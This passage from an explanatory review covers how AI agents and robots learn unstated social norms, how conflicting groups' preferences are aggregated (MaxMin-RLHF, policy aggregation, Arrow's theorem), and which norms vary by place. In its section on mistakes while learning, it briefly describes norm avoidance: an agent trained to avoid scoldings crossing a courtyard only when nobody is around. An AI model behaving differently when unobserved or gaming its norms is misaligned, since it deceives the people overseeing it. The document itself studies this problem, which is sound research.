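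Some of the false rules were harmless because they followed logically from true ones. Others came from coincidences. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55 percent dirty, so the newcomer sometimes inferred that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer often took their failures as evidence that there was no such duty.

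Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive when newcomers gradually replace experienced agents. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn it from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through and gave others less evidence of it.

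### Combining a few observations with self-play

An agent can learn faster if it already knows which conventions would work. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated drivers through self-play to cross a grid. Drivers gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. They learned to drive on the left in some of the 20 training runs and on the right in others, so self-play alone can't show an agent which side a particular group uses.

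Their solution adds a few observations *D* of the group that the agent will join. Each agent *i* maximizes

$$J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The first term is the reward from playing with the other agents, and the second is behavior cloning. With both terms, the agent learned which side the group drives on from 20 observations, two of each driver. Behavior cloning alone failed with the same 20 observations because they are too few to teach driving. The agent learns to drive through self-play and needs the observations only to learn which side to use.

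The method also worked in a hunting game where two agents earn more by cooperating but risk getting nothing if the other doesn't join in. Agents never learned to cooperate through self-play alone, but they often did after observing agents that cooperated.

The method assumes the group already has a stable convention. It also uses the observations during training, before the agent joins the group. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest fine-tuning after deployment as a possible extension.

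*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds observations of what people do, without the circumstances in which they do it, to an agent's training data. For example, a visitor can see that English drivers stay on the left without knowing what each driver is looking at. With this extra data, agents came closer to the existing convention, even with as few as two observations that included both the action and its circumstances. But Tucker and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample will teach the agent a different convention. This could happen to a robot that watched only a street with roadworks on one side.

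### Can language models infer an unstated rule?

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer a rule from other agents' behavior and sanctions. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, bank or library, where five to nine scripted agents are also present. The newcomer has to reach a target, such as the counter, and then leave.

Each place has one of 50 hidden rules, which are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't rely on norms it already knows:

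- 12 access rules, such as leaving only through the left door
- 11 procedure rules, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- 16 coordination rules, such as queuing in a zigzag
- 11 allocation rules, such as giving each shirt color its own seating area

A red X visible to everyone marks any agent that breaks the rule. The newcomer also loses points for its own violations. It has 200 steps to learn the rule, and it writes down what it thinks the rule is throughout. The researchers then test its final answer in new episodes with no further learning. The shortest route always involves a violation, and an episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without one.

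| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules | All rules, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

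Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 percent on the familiar layout. The larger models had little trouble with the tasks themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86.3 percent of its goals. Telling it the rule more than doubled its success rate, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule.

The human scores overstate how well a typical person would do, because the table includes only the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule.

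The models' beliefs improved most after their own penalties, less after other agents' penalties, and hardly at all after they watched agents obey the rule. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept this belief until it received a penalty itself. Every violation in NormGym gets a red X, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to rule out the belief.

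The prompt's design may be partly responsible. It kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so it no longer showed most of the obedient behavior. Even so, ten steps at that rate would include about 30 moves that contradicted the model's belief.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best version succeeded 13.7 percent of the time, up from zero, but still learned almost nothing from watching others.

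Real norms would be harder to infer in some ways, because they can change and people often hide their disapproval. But real norms are less arbitrary than zigzag queues, so a model would start with better guesses.

### Learning etiquette over repeated conversations

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests a model on real etiquette that nobody explains to it. The 1,264 scenarios come from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each one, the model tries to get something from a character with a given cultural background, played by a larger language model. The character should grant it only if the model follows a particular norm, and isn't supposed to mention that norm. After up to four turns, a judge scores the model 1 for following the norm, 0 for following it partly, or −1 for breaking it.

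The researchers gave six small open models two kinds of memory. One records the character's beliefs and desires and can update at every turn. The other turns the transcript and the score into written norms after each conversation. The models went through 50 scenarios per country three times. The table shows average scores. For the versions with memory, these averages cover only the second and third rounds.

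| Model | No memory | Updated every turn | Updated after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Prompting the models to reason about the situation at each turn, without any memory, brought only inconsistent gains.

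Even the best average score, 0.34, is modest, since it means that the model fully followed the norm in at most 67 percent of conversations. The improvement came partly from repetition, because the memory included notes from the same scenario. On new scenarios, Gemma4-E4B gained 0.12 points instead of 0.21.

Updating after each conversation worked better for every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify noise, which would be a reason for deployed agents to learn slowly. But the two memories also stored different things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

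Liu and colleagues also compared the norms that models wrote down with the real ones. In two of the three model families, larger and smaller models inferred similar norms, but the larger ones generally behaved better. Liu and colleagues conclude that smaller models have more trouble using norms than inferring them. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern in NormGym. The two studies used different models and norms, and a small model may already know something about Japanese business cards but nothing about zigzag queues. Liu and colleagues' measure of similarity also compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it could miss a wrong detail.

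The models also had more help than they would in real life, because a judge scored every conversation. The character gave away the norm in 8.3 percent of the 60 successful conversations that were checked.

### Mistakes while learning

The people around an agent have to put up with its mistakes while it learns. It could watch them before it acts, but NormGym suggests that current language models would learn little from watching.

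An agent can also follow a rule before it is sure the rule exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer obeyed a rule once the probability that it existed passed a threshold, and they suggest this approach where violations have serious consequences. If breaking a real rule is 20 times as bad as obeying one that doesn't exist, the agent should obey any rule with a probability above about 5 percent. It would then obey many false rules too, and enough of them might leave a robot unable to move.

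Until a robot knows the convention for passing, it can't choose a side by being cautious, because neither side is safer. It can slow down and show early which way it will go, as the best-coordinated robot did in the hallway experiment.

An agent may also learn to avoid sanctions instead of following norms. In NormGym the two are the same, because every violation draws a penalty. In practice, a robot trained to avoid scoldings could learn to cross the courtyard when nobody is around. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms. It proposes and tests a way to reduce this in reinforcement learning.

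### People who teach bad behavior

The robot in the first example would learn a norm from three pranksters who always pass on the right as easily as from three honest walkers. None of the experiments above included people who deliberately taught the agent bad behavior, so they don't show how well any safeguard would work against such teaching.

The same calculation can include a safeguard. Suppose the robot allows a 5 percent chance that everyone it sees on a given day is acting together and would pass on the right whatever the town's norm. Three passes on the right then raise its belief in keep-right from 30 percent to only 88 percent. If three more people pass on the right another day, its belief rises to about 99 percent, assuming that any pranks on the two days would be unrelated. This safeguard makes the robot learn more slowly, but people trying to mislead it have to keep trying for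 longer.

Engineers can also fix some rules in advance so that nothing the robot observes can change them. Ignoring unusual behavior is riskier, because the robot could also end up ignoring a minority's convention.

### Drift

Norms change, so an agent has to discount old evidence, but discounting makes it harder to learn norms that rarely come up. Suppose the robot multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.95 after each trip through the courtyard. If people would cross on 20 percent of trips when allowed, the robot's odds that crossing is prohibited can rise at most 87-fold, however long it watches without seeing anyone cross. If they would cross on only 2 percent of trips, the odds can rise by at most 50 percent. An engineer could discount evidence about rare situations more slowly, but the robot would then be slower to notice when those norms change.

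Repeated updates can also make an agent worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came by the second round, and the third didn't consistently add to it. They think some models revised their norms in unhelpful ways. But in a longer test, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 0.21 in the first round to 0.35 in the fifth. An engineer could keep earlier versions of the agent's norms and test each update on a fixed set of situations before using it.

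### Agents that copy one another

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how norms can emerge when agents observe one another, imitate successful behavior and respond to feedback. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan saw this happen with three learners that started without shared rules. The learners tried out possible rules, took one another's behavior as evidence, and came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

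The same process could change a town's norms. Suppose 60 percent of a town's people pass on the left and 40 percent on the right, but all its delivery robots pass on the right. A new robot that copies the more common side will pass on the right once robots make more than a sixth of all passes. Each robot that does so makes the right look more common to the next one. People may then switch sides too, since passing conventions are self-reinforcing.

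One safeguard is to make robots identifiable and exclude them when counting how common a behavior is. Another is to rely more on sanctions than on how common a behavior is. NormGym provides a little evidence for the second. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the scripted agents an unrelated habit that carried no penalty. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and its success rate stayed at 100 percent for six of the eight rules.

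Leaving robots out of the count works only until people start adapting to them. After that, even recordings that include only people will contain habits that began with the robots. Recordings from before the robots arrived would avoid this problem, but they become less reliable as people's own norms change.

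## If one policy must serve several groups, how should their constraints be combined?

When groups' norms conflict, even an agent that knows them all needs an aggregation rule, an explicit procedure for combining the groups' constraints or preferences into one policy. A robot in an airport may encounter members of several groups at once, so its location doesn't determine whose norm to follow. Training on pooled data also combines preferences, for example by Borda count, but only as a side effect.

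### One corridor, three groups

Suppose a luggage robot finds a line of people standing across a corridor. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much each of the robot's options would bother three invented groups. Each group forbids anything that scores above 5.

| Option | Group A (45% of travelers) | Group B (35%) | Group C (20%) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge people aside | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.55 |
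| Squeeze through a gap | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3.90 |
| Call out for room | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2.85 |
| Flash a light and wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The strictest rule forbids whatever any group forbids. If Π*₉* is the set of policies that group *g* permits, the robot has to choose from the policies that all the sets share:

$$\Pi=\bigcap_g \Pi_g$$

Here the robot may only flash its light, and if group A also objected to robots flashing lights at people, it would have no options left. The most permissive rule forbids only what all the groups forbid, which is nudging. The robot would then probably squeeze through, since that is fastest, although two of the three groups forbid it.

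A weighted sum multiplies each group's penalty by its share of travelers and adds the results. Calling out has the lowest total, even though group C forbids it. Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the option whose highest penalty for any group is lowest, which is the light, with a penalty of at most 4 for any group.

The result of a vote depends on the voting method. If all travelers vote for their favorite option, squeezing through wins with 45 percent. If they compare options two at a time, calling out beats squeezing through by 55 percent to 45 and the light by 80 to 20.

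The robot could also alternate between the groups' favorite options, using each in proportion to the group's size. Group A's average penalty would then be 1.5. Group C's would be 7.65, because the robot would do something group C forbids in four encounters out of five.

| Rule | Robot's choice | Who gains most | Who can block an option | Can it leave no option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid what any group forbids | Light | The strictest group | Any group | Yes |
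| Forbid only what all forbid | Probably squeezes through | The most permissive group | Only all groups together | Only if all groups forbid everything |
| Weighted sum | Calls out | Large groups and those with high costs | No group outright | No |
| Protect the worst-off | Light | The group with the most to lose | No group outright, but a very high cost works much like a veto | No |
| Vote for a favorite | Squeezes through | The largest group | Nobody alone | No |
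| Vote on each pair | Calls out | Whoever is in most majorities | Any majority | It can leave no winner |
| Take turns | Varies | Each group in its turn | Nobody | No |

### Restraint and conventions

Forbidding whatever any group forbids works well when the groups only want the robot to avoid certain actions. If the groups want at least 60, 90 and 120 centimeters of personal distance, a robot that keeps 120 satisfies all three. But this also limits where the robot can go. If someone stands in the middle of a corridor 2 meters wide, there is at most a meter on either side, so the robot can't pass.

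The same rule fails for conventions. Suppose a robot must get past a person standing in the middle of its path. Groups A and B keep right and forbid passing on the left, while group C keeps left and forbids passing on the right. A robot that obeys all three groups has no way past, though each convention alone leaves one side open. Forbidding only what all three groups forbid permits both sides but doesn't determine which one the robot should take.

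Soft constraints, which limit only an average, leave a little more room. If each group tolerated being passed on the wrong side in up to half of its encounters, a robot that alternated sides would satisfy everyone. If each tolerated it in only 40 percent, no policy would work, because the shares of left and right passes must add up to 100 percent.

So when the norm is a convention, the robot has to choose one side and signal it. Keeping right would match what 80 percent of these travelers expect. The hallway experiment suggests that group C loses little if it can see early where the robot is going. An airport could also paint arrows on the floor, which would tell travelers what to expect from one another as well as from the robot.

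### Combining policies without comparing scales

A weighted sum makes sense only if a cost of 4 means the same thing in every group. If someone had recorded group C's costs on a scale from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10, the light would have a lower weighted sum than calling out, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that learning from behavior makes this problem worse. Doubling a person's reward function doesn't change which policy is best for them, so an algorithm that watches them act can't recover the function's scale. But doubling it does change the sum of everyone's rewards, so it can change the policy the robot adopts for everyone.

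Their solution is to use each group's ranking of policies. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a geometric shape 𝒪 that contains every possible policy. A group's score for a policy π is the fraction of that shape, by volume, that the group likes no better than π:

$$F_g(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in\mathcal{O}:\ \langle x,R_g\rangle\le J_g(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

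*R* is the group's reward function, ⟨*x*, *R*⟩ is the long-run reward the group gets from policy *x*, and *J* is the long-run reward it gets from policy π. A score of 0.8 means the group likes π at least as well as 80 percent of all policies. Multiplying the group's rewards by ten doesn't change the score.

An engineer can combine these scores using many rules. One rule, quantile fairness, makes the lowest score as high as possible. The algorithm picks a target, checks whether any policy gives every group at least that score, and raises or lowers the target accordingly. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every group a score of at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, however many groups there are. An engineer facing incompatible soft constraints could run a similar search, loosening every group's limit together until some policy satisfies them all.

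Suppose the corridor robot never nudges anyone but can mix the other three options in any proportions. The fairest mix by this rule uses each option about a third of the time, and every group likes it better than about 53 percent of all mixes. Always flashing the light gets a score of 0 from group A, because no other mix is worse for that group. Yet the light bothers group A only 4 points out of 10, while squeezing through bothers group C 9. The method discards this difference to avoid comparing the groups' scales, which is a real loss if the scales are in fact comparable. It also treats prohibitions as preferences, so the robot would break group C's in about two-thirds of encounters.

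Another of their rules limits vetoes. A group with 20 percent of the people can block any of the 20 percent of policies it likes least. Group C could therefore block always squeezing through, and group A could block always flashing the light. These limited vetoes always leave at least one policy, whereas letting every group veto anything it dislikes could leave none.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about particular warehouses and had a randomly chosen reward scale. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

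| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Protect the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count over policies | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Protecting the worst-off did badly here because it also requires comparing rewards between people, so an arbitrary scale can determine who counts as worst off. But the random scales made this problem as visible as possible, and the experiment didn't include a simpler fix, which is to rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

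The method is practical only for small problems so far. Each rule took less than ten minutes with 243 states, six actions and ten people, but the researchers say going beyond thousands of states, actions or people will need better algorithms.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to language models. Their method starts with comparisons from labelers whose groups are unknown. It uses expectation–maximization to sort them into a preset number of groups and learn a reward model for each. The language model then learns a policy that solves

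$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *rᵤ* is group *u*'s reward, and the last term keeps the model close to its starting point. Each training step updates the model in favor of the group with the lowest expected reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated labelers wanted positive movie reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One policy could satisfy both groups because their wishes were compatible, unlike opposite passing conventions.

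A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

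The gain over the bottom row is large, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users in the training data for their method as evenly divided between the groups. The fairer comparison is therefore with the middle row, where the second group gains about 4 points. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. GPT-4 simulated the labelers and judged the answers, so the test didn't involve real people who disagreed.

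*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when one group supplies much less data than the others. Protecting the worst-off group doesn't help much if the estimate of its preferences is poor. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that data from a large group also improves the estimates for a small one.

The method also has a version of the scale problem. The formula for comparisons uses only the differences between a group's rewards, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the predicted choices. But the addition makes that group look better off, so training may favor another group instead.

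### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, has examined such trade-offs since the 1950s. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use the field's results instead of improvising. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the votes.

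The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can have every property one might want. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

1. It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if *x* ranks above *y* and *y* above *z*, then *x* ranks above *z*.
3. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, it ranks *x* above *y*.
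4. Its ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank *x* against *y*.
5. It has no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Voting rules usually violate the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The table applies the theorem with each group as a voter.

| Method | How it escapes the theorem |
|---|---|
| Forbidding what any group, or every group, forbids | It accepts only two-level judgments, permitted or forbidden |
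| Weighted sum, worst-off rule, MaxMin-RLHF | They use numerical costs or rewards, which rankings don't contain |
| Voting for a favorite, Borda count | They give up independence |
| Quantile fairness | It gives up independence, since a score depends on all the other policies |
| Voting on each pair | It gives up a consistent ranking, because majorities can run in a circle |
| Taking turns | It gives up a single fixed ranking, and a different group dictates each time |

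Giving up independence can let an engineer change the result by accident. Conitzer and colleagues describe a dinner vote in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its votes split and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. This matters for training chatbots because they often produce near-identical answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, though an engineer still has to define what counts as close.

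Conitzer and colleagues also suggest ways to make the aggregation rule explicit. Several people could rank the same answers, and a chosen voting rule could combine their rankings before training starts. Alternatively, a model could predict how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, and the system could hold a simulated vote. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) builds voting rules into the training loss, so an engineer can choose a rule by choosing a loss. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the research linking newer training methods to social choice theory is still at the preprint stage.

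### What recent results add

Majority preferences may often form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the number of labelers grows. That result must depend on how varied the labelers' preferences are, since the three groups in the corridor have no cycle and adding more people in the same proportions wouldn't create one.

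A maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice would beat it on average in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes one comparison, this method's worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction is nearly the best possible. But a robot that used a lottery to choose a passing side would need to signal which side it had chosen.

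Protecting the worst-off group requires better data than maximizing an average does. If each labeler makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two groups have strong opposite preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases under mild conditions, according to work that Halpern and colleagues review. So a company that wants to protect minorities should record which comparisons came from the same person.

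A reward model that scores answers using a limited set of features can rank one answer below another even if every labeler prefers the first. The model has to use the same features to fit all the other comparisons, and fitting those may mean getting the unanimous one wrong.

Most of this work concerns chatbots and labelers. It applies to a robot's constraints only by analogy, and none of these experiments put a robot among people from several cultures.

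### Who counts as a group, and how much?

Someone has to define the groups before an engineer can apply any rule. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort labelers by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Demographic groups are easier to explain to the public, but groups based on choices are more uniform.

Deciding what counts as a group can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. With one vote per group, the three groups' favorites in the corridor tie. If group A's members register as two groups, group A's favorite, squeezing through, wins. If any group can forbid an option, a recognized group of five people has the same veto as a group of 5,000. Weighting by population avoids both problems but makes small groups easy to outvote. In the weighted sum, group C would need about 38 percent of the total weight, almost double its share of travelers, for the robot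 to choose the light.

An engineer could also weight people by how much the robot affects them. Cleaners and shop workers meet it every day, while most travelers see it once. Conitzer and colleagues note that some of those affected, such as small children, can't easily state their preferences and may need representatives. They also discuss giving extra weight to experienced evaluators. This would violate anonymity, the democratic standard that swapping two people's ballots should not change the result.

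People who disagree could use separate AI systems instead. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up and goes to two restaurants. Separate systems work for chatbots, but travelers in a shared corridor all have to deal with the same robot.

### Gains from misreporting

A group that knows the rule may be able to gain by exaggerating. Under the worst-off rule, the robot flashes its light, but group B would rather it called out. If group B claims that the light bothers it 9 points instead of 4, calling out becomes the option that bothers its worst-off group least, at 8 points. Group B then gets its way, and group C is worse off.

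Averages are also easy to manipulate. The average of the three preferred distances, weighted by group size, is 82.5 centimeters, but group C could raise it to the 120 it wants by claiming to need about 310. That claim wouldn't change the weighted median, which is 90 centimeters. Conitzer and colleagues note that nobody can gain by lying under a median if each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preference. Under the same assumption, taking the largest distance is also safe, because group C already gets what it wants and the other groups can't lower the result.

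More complicated choices have no such easy solution. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF. It also proves that, in the worst case, any method that removes this incentive achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction for *k* labelers, or a third for three labelers. The proof relies on an older voting theorem, under which a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

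Letting a randomly chosen group decide removes the incentive to lie, because the group gains nothing by naming an option it likes less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a method that nobody can manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose learning each labeler's reward separately and taking the median of each weight across labelers, with an allowance for uncertainty. Under extra assumptions about the available policies, labelers gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow.

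Misreporting preferences is harder for demonstrators than for labelers. Alamdari and colleagues point out that demonstrators would have to act in a way that both misleads the learning algorithm about their reward and shifts the combined policy in their favor. A traveler can exaggerate on a survey in seconds, but to fake a preferred distance, they would have to walk differently whenever the robot is recording.

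## Which norms should vary by place, and which should stay fixed?

An agent may have good reason not to follow a local norm it can learn. A robot taxi should drive on the left in Japan, and a delivery robot can stand closer in a queue where everyone else does. But the methods that teach an agent these norms would also teach it to ignore pedestrians at crosswalks or to serve men before women, if the demonstrators did. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for deciding when an agent should not follow local custom, and each has a serious weakness.

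### Moral and conventional rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Children will typically accept calling a teacher by first name if the school allows it, but they won't accept hitting a classmate even if the school does. Royzman (2011) describes the underlying theory that people see acts such as stealing and hurting others as wrong, largely regardless of local rules, because these acts leave someone worse off.

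An engineer could use this test by asking labelers whether a behavior would be acceptable in a place where nobody had a rule against it, which can't be learned from demonstrations. The question has to be about everyone behaving that way, because a single driver on the wrong side of the road can kill someone, but nobody is worse off if a whole country drives on the left.

The evidence for Turiel's distinction came mostly from the kinds of harm that children do to each other. Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked people online about a much wider range of harms and didn't find the same pattern of answers (*Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction*, 2007). For example, people were more willing to accept whipping a sailor as punishment on a ship 300 years ago, when it was common, than on a modern ship, though the whipping hurts as much in both cases.

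The critics Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza replied that people do treat a harm as wrong everywhere when they also see it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered in *On the Morality of Harm* that even if the critics are right, the test then depends on what people consider unjust, and cultures disagree about that. Cultures can also disagree about what counts as harm. Royzman cites an earlier study of reactions to spitting at the dinner table, a standard example of a harmless offense. The best predictor of whether people treated it as a moral matter was whether they thought it did some kind of harm.

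### Hypernorms and thin morality

In the 1990s, the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee considered the similar problem of companies working in countries with different customs. They proposed that a community's norm deserves respect if most members follow it and approve of it, if they are free to object or leave, and if it doesn't violate a "hypernorm." Hypernorms are principles so basic that people can use them to judge any community's norms. Within the limits set by hypernorms, communities have "moral free space" to make their own rules.

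It is hard to decide which principles are hypernorms. Donaldson and Dunfee treat agreement among the world's religions, philosophies and legal systems as evidence that a principle is one. But most of those traditions gave women a lower status for most of their history, so a survey of them in 1800 would probably not have found a hypernorm of equality between men and women. Relying on agreement reproduces any mistake that most traditions share, much as training an agent on pooled data reproduces the habits of most demonstrators.

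The philosopher Michael Walzer made a related distinction between thin and thick morality in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalls watching news footage of people in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice," and knowing at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. Almost anyone could have marched with them, and Walzer calls this shared minimum thin morality. Thick morality is a society's full account of how to live, including how it distributes health care or honors the dead, and he expected it to differ from one society to another.

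Thin morality would forbid a robot to help a secret police force, but it gives little guidance on whether an elderly person may go to the front of a queue. Walzer thought people find thin morality by noticing where their thick moralities overlap, not that it came first and cultures built on it. An engineer who writes down this minimum therefore has to use the terms of some particular culture.

### Human rights law and consent

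Human rights law has the advantage that governments have already negotiated it and written it down. The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women even requires governments to work to change customs based on the idea that either sex is inferior.

The American Anthropological Association objected to this approach in 1947, a year before the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It asked how such a declaration could avoid being a statement of Western values. In 1948, 48 countries voted in favor of the declaration, none voted against and eight abstained. One of the eight was South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid, so a government's objection isn't always a defense of its people's culture. Nearly every country has joined the women's convention, but many did so with reservations, and the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based, never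 ratified it. These treaties also bind governments more directly than companies, and they don't cover most of what a robot does.

The last test is whether the people affected by a norm accept it. This test gives weight to local opinion without assuming that everyone shares the majority's view. But people may accept a bad custom because they would lose a job or their family's support if they refused, or because they have never seen an alternative. Requiring unanimous consent would also let any one person block a norm.

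### Four cases

The table shows the result of each test for four customs an agent might learn. "Local" means the agent should follow the custom where it exists, and "fixed" means it should refuse the custom everywhere.

| Test | Side of the road | Distance in a queue | Not yielding to pedestrians | Serving women or a minority last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or conventional | Local | Local | Fixed, if people see the risk as a harm | Fixed, if people see it as harmful or unjust |
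| Hypernorms | Local | Local | Fixed, if physical safety is a hypernorm | Fixed, if equality is a hypernorm |
| Thin morality | Local | Local | Unclear | Unclear, unless the treatment is severe |
| Human rights law | Local | Local, short of harassment | No specific rule | Fixed |
| Consent | Local | Local | Drivers accept it, but pedestrians may not | Depends on whether people can safely object |

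Under all five tests, the first two customs can vary by place, but the custom of driving on one side of the road also depends on a fixed rule. "Don't hit people" applies everywhere, and following it means keeping left in Tokyo and right in Berlin. An agent that learned only which side to use would be missing the fixed rule.

In a queue, the local distance is a reasonable default, but some people may want more room. In the single-file experiment, Indian walkers stopped 22 centimeters behind the person ahead. A robot that keeps that distance should still back off when someone edges away.

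Yielding to pedestrians is harder. Suppose only one driver in ten stops at crosswalks in some city. A car trained on local drivers would learn to stop about 10 percent of the time, or never if it always took the most common action. Pedestrians bear most of the risk, but driving data doesn't record what they would have preferred. Asking only whether local drivers follow the norm therefore leaves out the people endangered when drivers don't.

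Yet a car that drove as it would in a city where everyone stops could also hurt someone. A pedestrian who sees it stop may walk out in front of a car in the next lane whose driver doesn't intend to stop. The agent should yield wherever it drives, but it should predict what other drivers will do from local behavior and adapt how it yields to local expectations, for example by slowing early and watching the next lane.

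In the fourth case, a hotel robot learns from staff who serve men first. Human rights law gives the clearest answer, since the other tests depend on assumptions that people who defend the custom may reject. But treating groups differently isn't always treating one of them worse. Some railways reserve cars for women, and a robot patrolling a station should respect that. If many women in a town want more distance from strangers than men do, giving them more room is a courtesy, unlike serving them last. The recordings show different treatment in both cases, so an engineer would have to ask the women which differences they mind.

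### What people told the Moral Machine

The largest attempt to ask people about such choices is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* describes one dilemma in which the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, or hit a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site varied nine features of such scenes, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

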